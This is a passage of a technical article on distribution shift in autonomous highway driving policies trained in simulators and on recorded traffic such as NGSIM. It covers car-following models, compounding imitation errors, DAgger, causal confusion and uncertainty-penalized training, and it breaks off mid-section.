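# Distribution shift in driving policies trained on simulated highway traffic

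## How highway driving policies are trained in simulation, and what can change on the road

A driving policy is a function that takes what a car observes, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, and returns a driving action. Engineers can train a policy with machine learning instead of writing rules by hand, and much of this training takes place in traffic simulators. The situations that occur in training, and how often each occurs, make up the policy's training distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones that occur when the policy is used.

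In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Hoel, Wolff and Laine trained a policy to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway among cars with desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s. After training, they placed a stationary car in the truck's lane, and the truck braked too late and hit it.

### Learning by trial and learning from recordings

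Researchers usually model the driving task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, a reward, and a discount factor. In the truck experiment, the state is the position and speed of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the policy controls) and of every other vehicle within 200 m. Once per second, the policy picks one of ten actions. Nine combine an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s² with staying in lane, moving left or moving right, and the tenth is hard braking at 4 m/s².

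The learning algorithm receives a reward, a number that measures how good each second of driving was. The reward increases with the truck's speed, up to the truck's limit of 25 m/s. The truck loses 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, 10 for following another vehicle by less than 2.5 seconds or forcing one into an emergency stop, and 1 for starting a lane change. The simulator's rules for moving the other cars determine the transition model, which nobody writes down explicitly.

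A policy is good if it earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The truck experiment used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a collision one minute ahead counts a little over half as much as an immediate one.

In reinforcement learning, the policy takes an action, the simulator returns the next state and a reward, and an algorithm uses them to improve the policy. The truck's algorithm, a deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Each step of experience moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The trained policy takes the action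 with the highest estimate. In a state unlike any in training, the network still produces an estimate for each of the ten actions and the policy still takes the action with the highest one, even though none of the estimates is based on experience of similar states.

Training takes a lot of driving. The truck policy took five million steps of one second each, or about 58 days of simulated driving, which ran in 36 hours on a desktop computer. Other tasks need less. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) trained a car to merge from an on-ramp in 200,000 steps of a tenth of a second, or under six hours of simulated driving. The state has only eleven numbers (distances to the merging point, speeds, and the merging car's own acceleration), and the action is a single acceleration between −4.5 and 2.5 m/s².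 Even so, such a policy's early actions are close to random and would be unsafe on a public road.

Imitation learning starts from recorded driving instead. The recording yields pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ of a situation and what the human driver did in it, and the algorithm chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ so that its actions come close to the human ones:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big)$$

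where $\ell$ measures the difference between two actions. This needs no reward and no crashes. It has a cost, though: the training states are the ones that competent drivers got themselves into, and a recording does not contain what would have happened had the driver acted otherwise.

### The simulators and the recordings

Studies of highway driving often use SUMO, highway-env and CARLA. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source traffic simulator from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, that moves each vehicle individually through a road network. According to DLR's *SUMO at a Glance*, its simulations are deterministic unless the user turns on a source of randomness. The highway-env package contains ten small driving tasks. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists among them fast driving on a multilane highway and merging through dense traffic. CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator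 that also produces camera images, so a policy can learn from images instead of a list of positions. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) classifies both CARLA and SUMO as simulators whose traffic follows hand-written rules.

The NGSIM recordings (Next Generation Simulation, a US government programme) are a common source of real trajectories. Researchers filmed two freeways, US 101 in Los Angeles and I-80 in Emeryville, and two city streets, and software extracted every vehicle's position ten times per second, as *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* describes. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), the US 101 part covers about 640 m of road for 45 minutes on the morning of 15 June 2005, while congestion was building up. A policy that imitates only these drivers learns from one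 morning's traffic on a stretch that a car at 25 m/s crosses in 26 seconds.

### How a simulated driver follows and changes lanes

Most highway experiments need other cars, and somebody has to specify how those cars behave. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for the acceleration of a car that follows another. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In its usual form it reads

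$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\Big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\,\Big], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Three quantities change from moment to moment: the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is the car's speed minus that of the car ahead. The gap the driver wants at that moment is $s^*$. The exponent $\delta$, nearly always 4, sets how the acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. The remaining five parameters describe the driver. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives typical freeway values of these for different temperaments.

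| Symbol | Meaning | Normal | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed | 120 km/h | 100 km/h | 140 km/h |
| $T$ | desired time gap | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap at a standstill | 2 m | 4 m | 1 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

On an empty road, $s$ is very large and the last term in the bracket vanishes. The car then accelerates at $a$ from a standstill and less and less as it nears $v_0$. Behind another car, the last term dominates, and it grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap $s^*$ to the actual gap $s$. The $\Delta v$ part of $s^*$ makes the car brake early when it approaches a slower one. This keeps braking near $b$ in ordinary approaches, but the car brakes harder if the gap becomes too small.

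Suppose now that a line of identical cars travels steadily at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Acceleration and closing speed are both zero, and solving the formula for the gap gives

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}$$

At a speed of 25 m/s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, an exponent of 4 and a minimum gap of 2 m, the denominator is $\sqrt{1-(25/30)^4} \approx 0.7195$. With a time gap of 1 s, the steady gap is 27/0.7195, or about 37.5 m. With a time gap of 0.5 s, it is 14.5/0.7195, or about 20.2 m.

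Both time gaps come from Lin and colleagues, who use 1 s by default and vary it down to 0.5 s. The change affects the policy's input every second. With cars 5 m long, density rises from about 24 to about 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane. A 16 m truck like the one in the opening example would have 21.5 m to spare in the larger gap and 4.2 m in the smaller, so a lane change that was routine in training would work only if another driver made room.

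Simulators differ from one another by as much. Farama Foundation's *Behavior*, which documents the simulated drivers of highway-env, lists a default time gap of 1.5 s and a default standstill gap of 10 m. At the same two speeds, these defaults produce a steady gap of 66 m. A policy moved from one standard simulator to another can therefore face a considerable shift before it is ever used on a road.

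A lane-change model determines whether and when a simulated car moves to the next lane. The one in highway-env, called MOBIL, applies two tests. The move must not force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit, for which Kesting and colleagues suggest about 4 m/s². It must also bring enough benefit:

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] \ge \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

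Here $a$ and $\tilde a$ are accelerations before and after the lane change, for the car itself ($c$), its new follower ($n$) and its old follower ($o$). The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the two followers count, and $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ is the smallest gain that justifies a lane change. Since these accelerations come from the car-following formula, a shorter time gap also affects which lane changes the other cars make. SUMO's SL2015 model, which Lin and colleagues use, instead adds up the speed advantage of the other lane over successive steps, halves the total whenever the advantage turns negative, and allows the lane change once the total passes a threshold.

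Rule-based drivers don't capture the full range of human driving, which affects any policy trained among them. Kesting and colleagues point out that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, and that the crashes that do occur in these simulations don't explain real ones. Chen and colleagues add that IDM is deterministic and has trouble producing varied traffic. Changing its time gap can make a driver follow too closely or too far back, but it can't reproduce a driver distracted by a phone.

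### Four sources of shift

Some distribution shift comes from the policy's own errors, even when the road and the other drivers have not changed. If a policy trained to imitate human drivers steers slightly wrong, it ends up slightly off the path they took, where it has fewer training examples, so its next action is likely to be worse. This is less of a problem for policies trained with reinforcement learning when they drive in their own simulator, because they train on the states that their own actions lead to.

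Other drivers are a second source of distribution shift. They may keep shorter gaps than the simulated drivers or refuse to let the ego vehicle in, and there may also be more of them.

The vehicle and its sensors can also differ from those in the simulation. In a simple simulator, a command to brake at 1 m/s² immediately produces exactly that deceleration, whereas a loaded truck on a downhill stretch brakes later and less strongly. At 25 m/s, a vehicle travels 12.5 m during a half-second delay. The truck policy of Hoel and colleagues received the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 200 m, which no radar or camera provides.

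Finally, some events on the road never occur in training, such as a stopped car or an oncoming vehicle on a one-way carriageway. Situations that are missing from the training distribution, or very rare in it, are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD).

These sources overlap in practice, and a more formal distinction cuts across them. Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that the vehicle is in state $s$ at time $t$, let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there, and let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the transition model. Then

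$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

A change in which states the policy visits is a change in $d$, which researchers call covariate shift. It can occur while $P$ stays the same. Covariate shift includes the effects of the policy's own errors and most rare events. A change in $P$ means that the same action in the same state now has different results.

The car-following formula illustrates the latter. The ego vehicle changes lane at 25 m/s and ends up 20 m ahead of a car travelling at the same speed. That car's driver has a desired speed of 30 m/s, a standstill gap of 2 m and a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s². If the driver's time gap is 1 s, the formula gives braking at about 1.8 m/s². If it is 0.5 s, the formula gives about 0.01 m/s², which is almost no braking. A policy that has learned to count on the follower dropping back will be wrong in the second case,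 and it could not tell the two cases apart from its input at the moment of the lane change, because the positions and speeds are identical.

A change in $P$ usually changes $d$ as well, since $P$ appears in the equation for $d$, but $d$ can change while $P$ stays the same. Sensor faults fit neither description neatly, because the policy may receive wrong observations even though the true state of the road and its response to actions are unchanged. The classification also depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state included each driver's time gap, a population of closer followers would count as a change in the states visited. The policy cannot observe time gaps, so in terms of what it does observe, the road responds differently.

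### Missing data and chance

A driving policy can be uncertain about an outcome because of chance in the traffic itself or because it lacks relevant data. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) gives examples of both. When a car approaches an intersection with a blocked view, another vehicle may or may not come out. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data can't remove. Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for example, a policy trained on ordinary driving meets a speeding driver or an accident, and more data of the right kind reduces it.

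Written as variances, with $R$ for the return after a given action and $\theta$ for the network parameters that the training data leave open, the total splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\big)$$

The first part is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if the right parameters were known. The second, epistemic part is how much the average outcome varies across parameter values that all fit the data. An ordinary deep Q-network estimates neither, because it outputs a single number for each action.

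Other drivers' hidden habits can vary within the range covered in training or fall outside it. If followers in training kept time gaps anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 s, a policy that receives only positions and speeds cannot distinguish which kind of follower is behind it, so the follower's reaction is effectively random to the policy. If every follower in training kept a 1 s gap, the policy has no data on drivers who follow more closely.

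The example of a truck approaching a stationary car shows the difference between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing training experience. Chance plays hardly any part, because the car will stay where it is and the truck will hit it unless it stops in time, but the network lacked experience of stationary cars. In dense but familiar traffic, the network has plenty of data, but the driver ahead may still brake or not, so a larger safety margin is sensible. For the stationary car, the useful responses are to add such cars to the training or to switch to a simple, cautious action, such as hard braking, while there is still room to brake.

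## Policies learned from recorded traffic: compounding errors and exploited models

A policy that imitates recorded drivers can match their actions at almost every recorded moment and still leave the road when it drives by itself. It was trained on situations that resulted from the human drivers' actions, but once it is driving, its own actions determine which situations come next.

Suppose such a policy steers a car along a straight lane at 25 m/s and lets the heading drift half a degree to the left. The car then moves sideways at about 0.22 m/s, so after two seconds it is 0.44 m off the line the recorded drivers took. In a lane 3.7 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide reaches the marking after a little over four seconds. Human drivers correct such drifts early, so the recordings contain many cars near the middle of the lane and very few that are half a metre off and still heading outwards. The policy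 therefore has the least data where it needs to correct, and each further error takes the car into rarer states.

Speed errors accumulate in the same way. If the policy follows a car at a gap of 37.5 m and drives 1 m/s too fast, the gap shrinks to 27.5 m in ten seconds. If few recorded drivers followed that closely at that speed, the training data has few examples of how to widen the gap again.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a simple case from a racing game. A person drives around the track, and an algorithm fits a linear function from screen images to steering angles. The car soon drives off the road. Bagnell rules out the usual explanations. A linear function is good enough for the task, the errors on held-out images are close to the training errors, and a very large training set does not help. Unlike in ordinary prediction problems, each error changes all the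 later inputs. Bagnell notes that Dean Pomerleau, who trained a small neural network to steer a test vehicle from camera images in the late 1980s, already generated synthetic training data to deal with this problem.

### How much the errors can cost

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Let the policy make $T$ decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for every step spent off the road). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the drive.

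Until its first error, the policy is in the same states as the expert and pays the same cost. The probability of at least one error by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. After an error, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for that of the expert, this gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\varepsilon_k \le J(\pi^*) + T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\varepsilon_k = J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

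For 400 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as $400^2 \times 0.001 = 160$. If errors did not compound, it would be $400 \times 0.001 = 0.4$. At one decision per second, 400 steps take less than seven minutes and cover 10 km at 25 m/s.

The expected number of bad steps reaches the upper bound of 160 only if all the errors fall on the first decision, so that the policy goes wrong there with probability 0.4 and stays wrong for all 400 steps. If errors are equally likely at every step and the car never recovers, the expected number is about 70, still about 175 times the figure without compounding.

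Recovery matters more than the exact form of the sum. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as the time over which one mistake can still do damage. If the car always returns to familiar states within 20 steps, the 0.4 errors expected in the example do damage for at most 20 steps each, or 8 steps in total.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert labels the states that the policy reaches. The expert drives first, and the algorithm fits a policy to the resulting data. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken in each state, without that action affecting the car. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it, and repeats.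 The expert can also control the car for a fraction of the time in the early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and visit states that later policies never will.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road in one round, the next round's training set contains the expert's corrections for exactly that position. The bound changes accordingly:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

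Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the drive. Each of the $T$ replacements changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at that step.

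For 400 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.4 if $u$ is 1, 8 if $u$ is 20, and 160 if $u$ is 400. On a highway, $u$ depends on the mistake. An expert can undo a drift of 30 cm in a second or two, but not a lane change into the side of a truck. For mistakes that can't be undone, the bound is no better than for plain imitation, though DAgger can still help by making them rarer.

The guarantee also requires that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well on all the collected states. If none can, the error stays large even after more rounds of DAgger.

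Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller set the steering five times per second from an image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. With plain imitation, the kart did not fall less often as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. Bagnell puts the rate at three to four falls per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. However, the track had no traffic, and the kart moved at a fixed speed.

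DAgger is hard to apply to recorded highway traffic. Researchers can't ask the drivers filmed on US 101 in 2005 what they would have done half a metre further left. Someone else could label such states afterwards, but would have to choose a steering angle from a reconstructed scene without experiencing its effect. Collecting the policy's mistakes on a real highway would require letting it drive there before it is finished.

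Even an expert in the car can give poor corrections. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, and experts then struggle to give useful corrections. HG-DAgger, a DAgger variant, lets the expert take over when the situation becomes unsafe and hand back control afterwards. Methods of this kind tend to do well in experiments, but long stretches of expert driving can take the vehicle far from the states the policy would reach alone.

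### When longer drives make imitation worse

Quadratic growth in error is the worst case under one set of assumptions, and theory since 2024 has found both milder and more severe cases. If the actions are discrete choices, growth is at most polynomial in the number of steps. It can disappear altogether with a suitable training loss, according to the review of earlier work in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). Such favourable results assume that some policy of the chosen type can reproduce the expert's behaviour from the inputs it receives.

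A policy trained on recorded traffic often cannot represent the expert, because the recordings omit information the driver used. A human driver may brake because of brake lights three cars ahead, whereas a policy trained on NGSIM trajectories receives only positions and speeds. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined imitation under partial observation and found that error grew strongly with task length for plain imitation and less for DAgger. In earlier experiments, where the policy could represent the expert, length had little effect. The contrast suggests that the policy's inability to represent the expert matters more than a shortage of data. If the same holds on highways, many more hours of the same kind of recording would not stop errors from compounding.

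Inconsistent experts are another problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyzes learning from noisy expert feedback and finds that the difficulty of learning from fixed data grows exponentially with the length of the task, but only polynomially if the learner can keep querying the expert. Human drivers are noisy experts, since the same driver may respond differently to the same gap at different times.

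The original bound is of little use for steering and acceleration, which are usually continuous. It depends on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, and a learned steering angle almost never exactly equals the human one. The error rate is then close to 1, and the bound exceeds the largest possible cost. Measuring how far apart the actions are is more informative, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small differences on the recorded states can grow exponentially when the policy drives. An error that grows by 1% per step is about 54 times as large after 400 steps.

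Their result applies even to systems in which disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings are not enough to tell which system the policy is controlling. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore destabilizes one of the systems. The proof establishes that such cases exist, but it does not show that highway driving is one of them. In a simulation of a system built to be difficult in this way, zero or random control inputs at first produced larger errors than the learned policies, but smaller errors in the long run.

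Simchowitz and colleagues show, however, that plain imitation works with limited compounding if the expert's recorded trajectories are spread widely enough around the usual path. Policies that commit to several actions at once can also avoid exponential error growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that this works when the system is stable without feedback from the policy, because the policy then has fewer chances to amplify its own errors. For other systems, they add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's recoveries from them. This requires an expert who eventually brings the system back after a disturbance, but not one who can be asked repeatedly about the policy's mistakes. On HalfCheetah,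 a standard simulated running robot, such noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds.

A car under direct steering control does not meet the stability condition, because a heading error of half a degree does not shrink by itself. A policy that outputs a short path for a separate tracking controller comes closer to meeting it, because the controller corrects small deviations. Researchers can add noise during demonstrations with a test driver on a closed track, but roadside recordings contain only the variation that ordinary drivers produced. In the I-80 and US 101 data, probably few of those drivers were half out of their lane.

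### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. At ten recorded positions per second, a driver's acceleration hardly changes from one frame to the next, so a policy that receives the car's recent speeds can predict the next action quite well by repeating the last one. It should instead brake because the car ahead is slowing down. In the recordings, these two cues nearly always agree because the human driver has already begun to respond to the car ahead, so the training loss is almost the same whichever cue the policy uses.

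Once the policy drives, the recent actions are its own. If it has been holding a constant speed and repeats its last action, it will not brake even as the gap closes. Researchers call this causal confusion: the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's decision instead of on what caused it. More recordings of the same kind do little to help because they contain the same correlation. Removing past speeds from the input removes the misleading cue but can also remove information the policy needs to judge how fast it is approaching another car. DAgger helps because it produces states in which the policy has not begun to brake and the expert says it should.

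### Training a policy inside a learned traffic model

Instead of training a policy to copy each action, developers can learn a model of traffic from the recordings and train the policy inside it. The model predicts the next state from the recent states and the ego vehicle's action. An algorithm can then let the policy drive for many steps in the model, add up the predicted penalties for coming too close to other cars or leaving the lane, and adjust the policy to reduce the total. Training then includes the predicted results of the policy's own actions, which removes one cause of compounding errors.

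Training a policy in a model learned from recorded traffic creates another problem, because the model is accurate only near the recorded data. Elsewhere its predictions are arbitrary, and some are too favourable. Suppose that 100 possible actions all have a true cost of 0.5 and that the model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 0.25, but the true cost of that action is still 0.5. Choosing the lowest prediction therefore favours actions whose cost the model underestimates, and training a policy repeats this kind of choice across many steps of driving.

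If the policy could also drive in the real environment, it would go to the states that the model rates too favourably, and the new data would tend to correct the model. A fixed set of recordings provides no new data, so this correction never happens.

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, measured how serious this problem is using the NGSIM recording of Interstate 80, which covers 45 minutes of traffic on six lanes and an on-ramp as congestion built up. The recording yields 5,596 vehicle trajectories with about two million state transitions. They used 80% of the trajectories for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

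Each state consists of a 117-by-24-pixel image showing the lane markings, the neighbouring cars and the ego vehicle, and a vector giving the ego vehicle's position and velocity. An action is a change in speed and a change in direction. The traffic model, a neural network, takes in the 20 most recent states and predicts the next image and the next position and velocity. One version is deterministic. A stochastic version also takes in a random variable $z$, which represents whatever the other drivers may do that the past does not determine.

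To keep the policy near the data, Henaff and colleagues added a penalty for the model's uncertainty. They ran the same prediction through several copies of the network, each with a different random selection of its internal units switched off, a technique called dropout. Training chooses the policy's parameters $\psi$ to solve

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Big], \qquad U(\hat s_{t+1}) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_k\Big(f_{\theta_k}(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)_j\Big)$$

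$C$ is the driving cost, which combines closeness to other cars with 0.2 times the overlap with lane markings. $f_{\theta_k}$ is the $k$-th copy of the network, and $U$ sums the variance between copies over all $d$ numbers in the predicted state. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Training has made the copies agree in states like those in the recordings, but not in states far from the data, so their predictions differ there.

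Two details keep the penalty from discouraging ordinary driving in dense traffic. All the copies receive the same value of $z$, so $U$ mainly measures epistemic uncertainty rather than randomness in other drivers' behavior. The experimenters also set the penalty to zero whenever $U$ was below its average on the training data for the same number of predicted steps. Here $U$ is used only during training, though it can also serve as an alarm while a car is driving.

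### Results on Interstate 80

Henaff and colleagues tested their policies using log replay. The ego vehicle started at the beginning of the road segment at its recorded speed, and all the other cars repeated their recorded trajectories. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle reached the end without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Policy | Traffic model used in training | Mean distance | Success rate |
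|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | none | 209.4 m | 100% |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | none | 87.3 m | 16.2% |
| One-step imitation | none | 73.8 m | 7.3% |
| Driving cost only | deterministic | 11.9 m | 0% |
| Driving cost only | stochastic | 17.1 m | 0% |
| Match recorded trajectories over many steps | deterministic | 157.4 m | 63.7% |
| Match recorded trajectories over many steps | stochastic | 70.0 m | 4.6% |
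| Driving cost and uncertainty penalty | deterministic | 162.4 m | 69.1% |
| Driving cost and uncertainty penalty | stochastic | 166.8 m | 71.8% |
| Driving cost and uncertainty penalty | stochastic, with changed training of $z$ | 171.2 m | 74.8% |

One-step imitation did worse than keeping the car's speed and direction constant. The imitating policy often veered into other lanes, as expected when errors compound, whereas a car with constant speed and direction stays in its lane on a straight road. The policy's input also included the car's own recent motion, so causal confusion may have contributed, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of compounding errors.

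The policies trained on driving cost alone did worst and failed within about 12 to 17 m. A separate comparison of predicted costs shows why. Without the penalty, the policy had a lower predicted cost than with it (0.05 versus 0.13), but its uncertainty was much higher (1,081 versus 0.4) and its success rate was 0% rather than 73.5%.

Training a policy to match whole recorded trajectories through the deterministic model was also effective. Without any uncertainty penalty, this policy succeeded in 63.7% of runs. Like one-step imitation, it learned from what the human drivers did, but its training also counted large deviations that an action caused several steps later. Training over longer predicted drives greatly improved the results of both this method and the penalized one. Much of the gain over one-step imitation therefore seems to come from training on the delayed effects of actions. The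 penalty becomes essential when the policy minimizes a driving cost and has no recorded trajectory to keep it near the data.

The same matching method succeeded in only 4.6% of runs with the stochastic model. During this training, the values of $z$ came from the recorded future, and the model could use them to account for changes caused by the ego vehicle's own action, so it responded too weakly to that action. Henaff and colleagues reduced this problem in the penalized policy by sometimes replacing $z$ with an unrelated random value while training the model, which raised success from 71.8% to 74.8%. Even with the changed model, success fell from 72.1% to 30.8% when they trained the penalized policy with $z$ taken from the recorded future.

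Policies could also exploit the driving cost. The required safety distance grew with speed, so a policy could lower its cost just by slowing down. In the experiments, policies slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close, so the experimenters changed the training to prevent policies from lowering the cost this way.

### What replayed neighbours do to the figures

The other cars in these tests did not react to the ego vehicle. If it reached a point a little later than the recorded driver had, the car behind could drive into it, whereas a real driver would have braked. Henaff and colleagues think this probably made the task harder, which would make the policy's 73.5% an underestimate. The humans' 100% comes from recorded trajectories without collisions, in which the neighbouring drivers were reacting to them. The gap between the two figures therefore does not cleanly measure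 how much worse the policy drives.

Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. A replayed driver never speeds up to close a gap in response to the policy's car, or brakes in surprise and disrupts the traffic behind. The space occupied by the original recorded car also stays open for the whole run, so a policy that stays near the recorded path has a clear space to drive in. The net effect on the success rates is unknown.

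The largest differences do not depend on whether the neighbouring cars react. If a policy fails within 17 m and a car that does nothing travels 87 m among the same replayed neighbours, the policy's own actions caused the failure. The smaller differences, such as 69.1% against 74.8%, could change if the neighbours reacted. Even the best policy failed in about a quarter of runs on a stretch of roughly 200 m.

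### Learning from failures without an expert

Some methods create recovery data by hand, shifting the recorded car sideways and computing a smooth path back, but these invented errors may not resemble those the policy makes. Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, let the policy produce its own errors and replaced the expert's correction with an automatic check. They experimented on a mixed set of CARLA scenarios that includes some highway situations, but did not test highway driving separately.

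Their policy is a planner that generates a set of candidate trajectories and gives each one a probability $P(\tau)$. In ordinary imitation, training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the expert's path. The researchers then ran the trained planner in 12-second log-replay scenarios and collected the states from every scenario in which it failed, for example by colliding, leaving the road or getting stuck. Nobody knows what the expert would have done in those states. But the other vehicles repeat their recordings, so their future positions are known, and a program can check each candidate for collisions and broken traffic rules. Training then minimizes

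$$\ell_{\text{valid}} = -\log \sum_{\tau \in C_{\text{valid}}} P(\tau)$$

where $C_{\text{valid}}$ is the set of candidates that pass the check. The planner may prefer any of them. To keep what it has already learned, it continues to train on expert data at the same time, and the researchers collect new failures as it improves.

In 220 short CARLA scenarios with reactive traffic, plain imitation succeeded in 48.7%, a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning in 60.4%, and validity learning on failures in 72.3%. The expert, a hand-tuned rule-based planner, succeeded in 84.3%. In separate log-replay tests, the share of scenarios with a collision fell from 29.1% with plain imitation to 15.7%.

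When Arasteh and colleagues applied the same loss to the expert's states instead of the failure states, the success rate in the reactive tests was 49.2%, hardly better than plain imitation. The improvement therefore came from training on states that the planner's own mistakes had produced, as in DAgger. The new loss made those states usable without an expert.

The automatic check treats the other vehicles' recorded paths as fixed, a weakness that would matter more on a crowded highway. A car merging into dense traffic often needs the driver behind to open a gap, but a replayed driver will not respond to the merging car. The check would then reject a merge that a real driver would have allowed, and a planner trained on such labels could learn to wait at the end of the ramp.

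## When other drivers behave differently from those in the simulator

Reactive traffic removes one weakness of log replay, because a simulated driver brakes when the ego vehicle merges in front. Most simulators calculate this response from a few formulas with fixed parameters, so simulated drivers are much more regular than human ones. A policy trained among them can learn to depend on that regularity and fail among drivers who behave only slightly differently.

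### Regularities that a policy can exploit

Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 20 m/s, 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s, and holds its speed. A simulated driver that follows the IDM responds at once and can avoid a collision by braking steadily at about 0.8 m/s². A human driver who looks away for two seconds has only 5 m left and needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². If the driver looks away for three seconds, the cars collide. If every follower in training brakes on time, the policy is never penalized for choosing such a small gap, and waiting for a larger one only delays the merge.

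If the other simulated cars all have the same top speed, then on an uncrowded road they all end up driving at that speed, and the distances between them stay the same. The policy can then do well without using their speeds, because those inputs hardly ever change. A large gap between two cars also stays open, since the driver behind is already going as fast as possible. On a real road, that driver may speed up and close it.

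Experimenters can produce such uniform traffic by accident. By default, SUMO multiplies the speed limit by a different random factor for each car, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so desired speeds vary. But if the experimenter sets the cars' maximum speed well below the limit, every unobstructed car drives at exactly that maximum.

The training reward does not reveal that a policy relies on these regularities. Let $\xi$ stand for the parameters of the surrounding drivers, and let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ among such drivers. Training on drivers from a distribution $p$ maximizes

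$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

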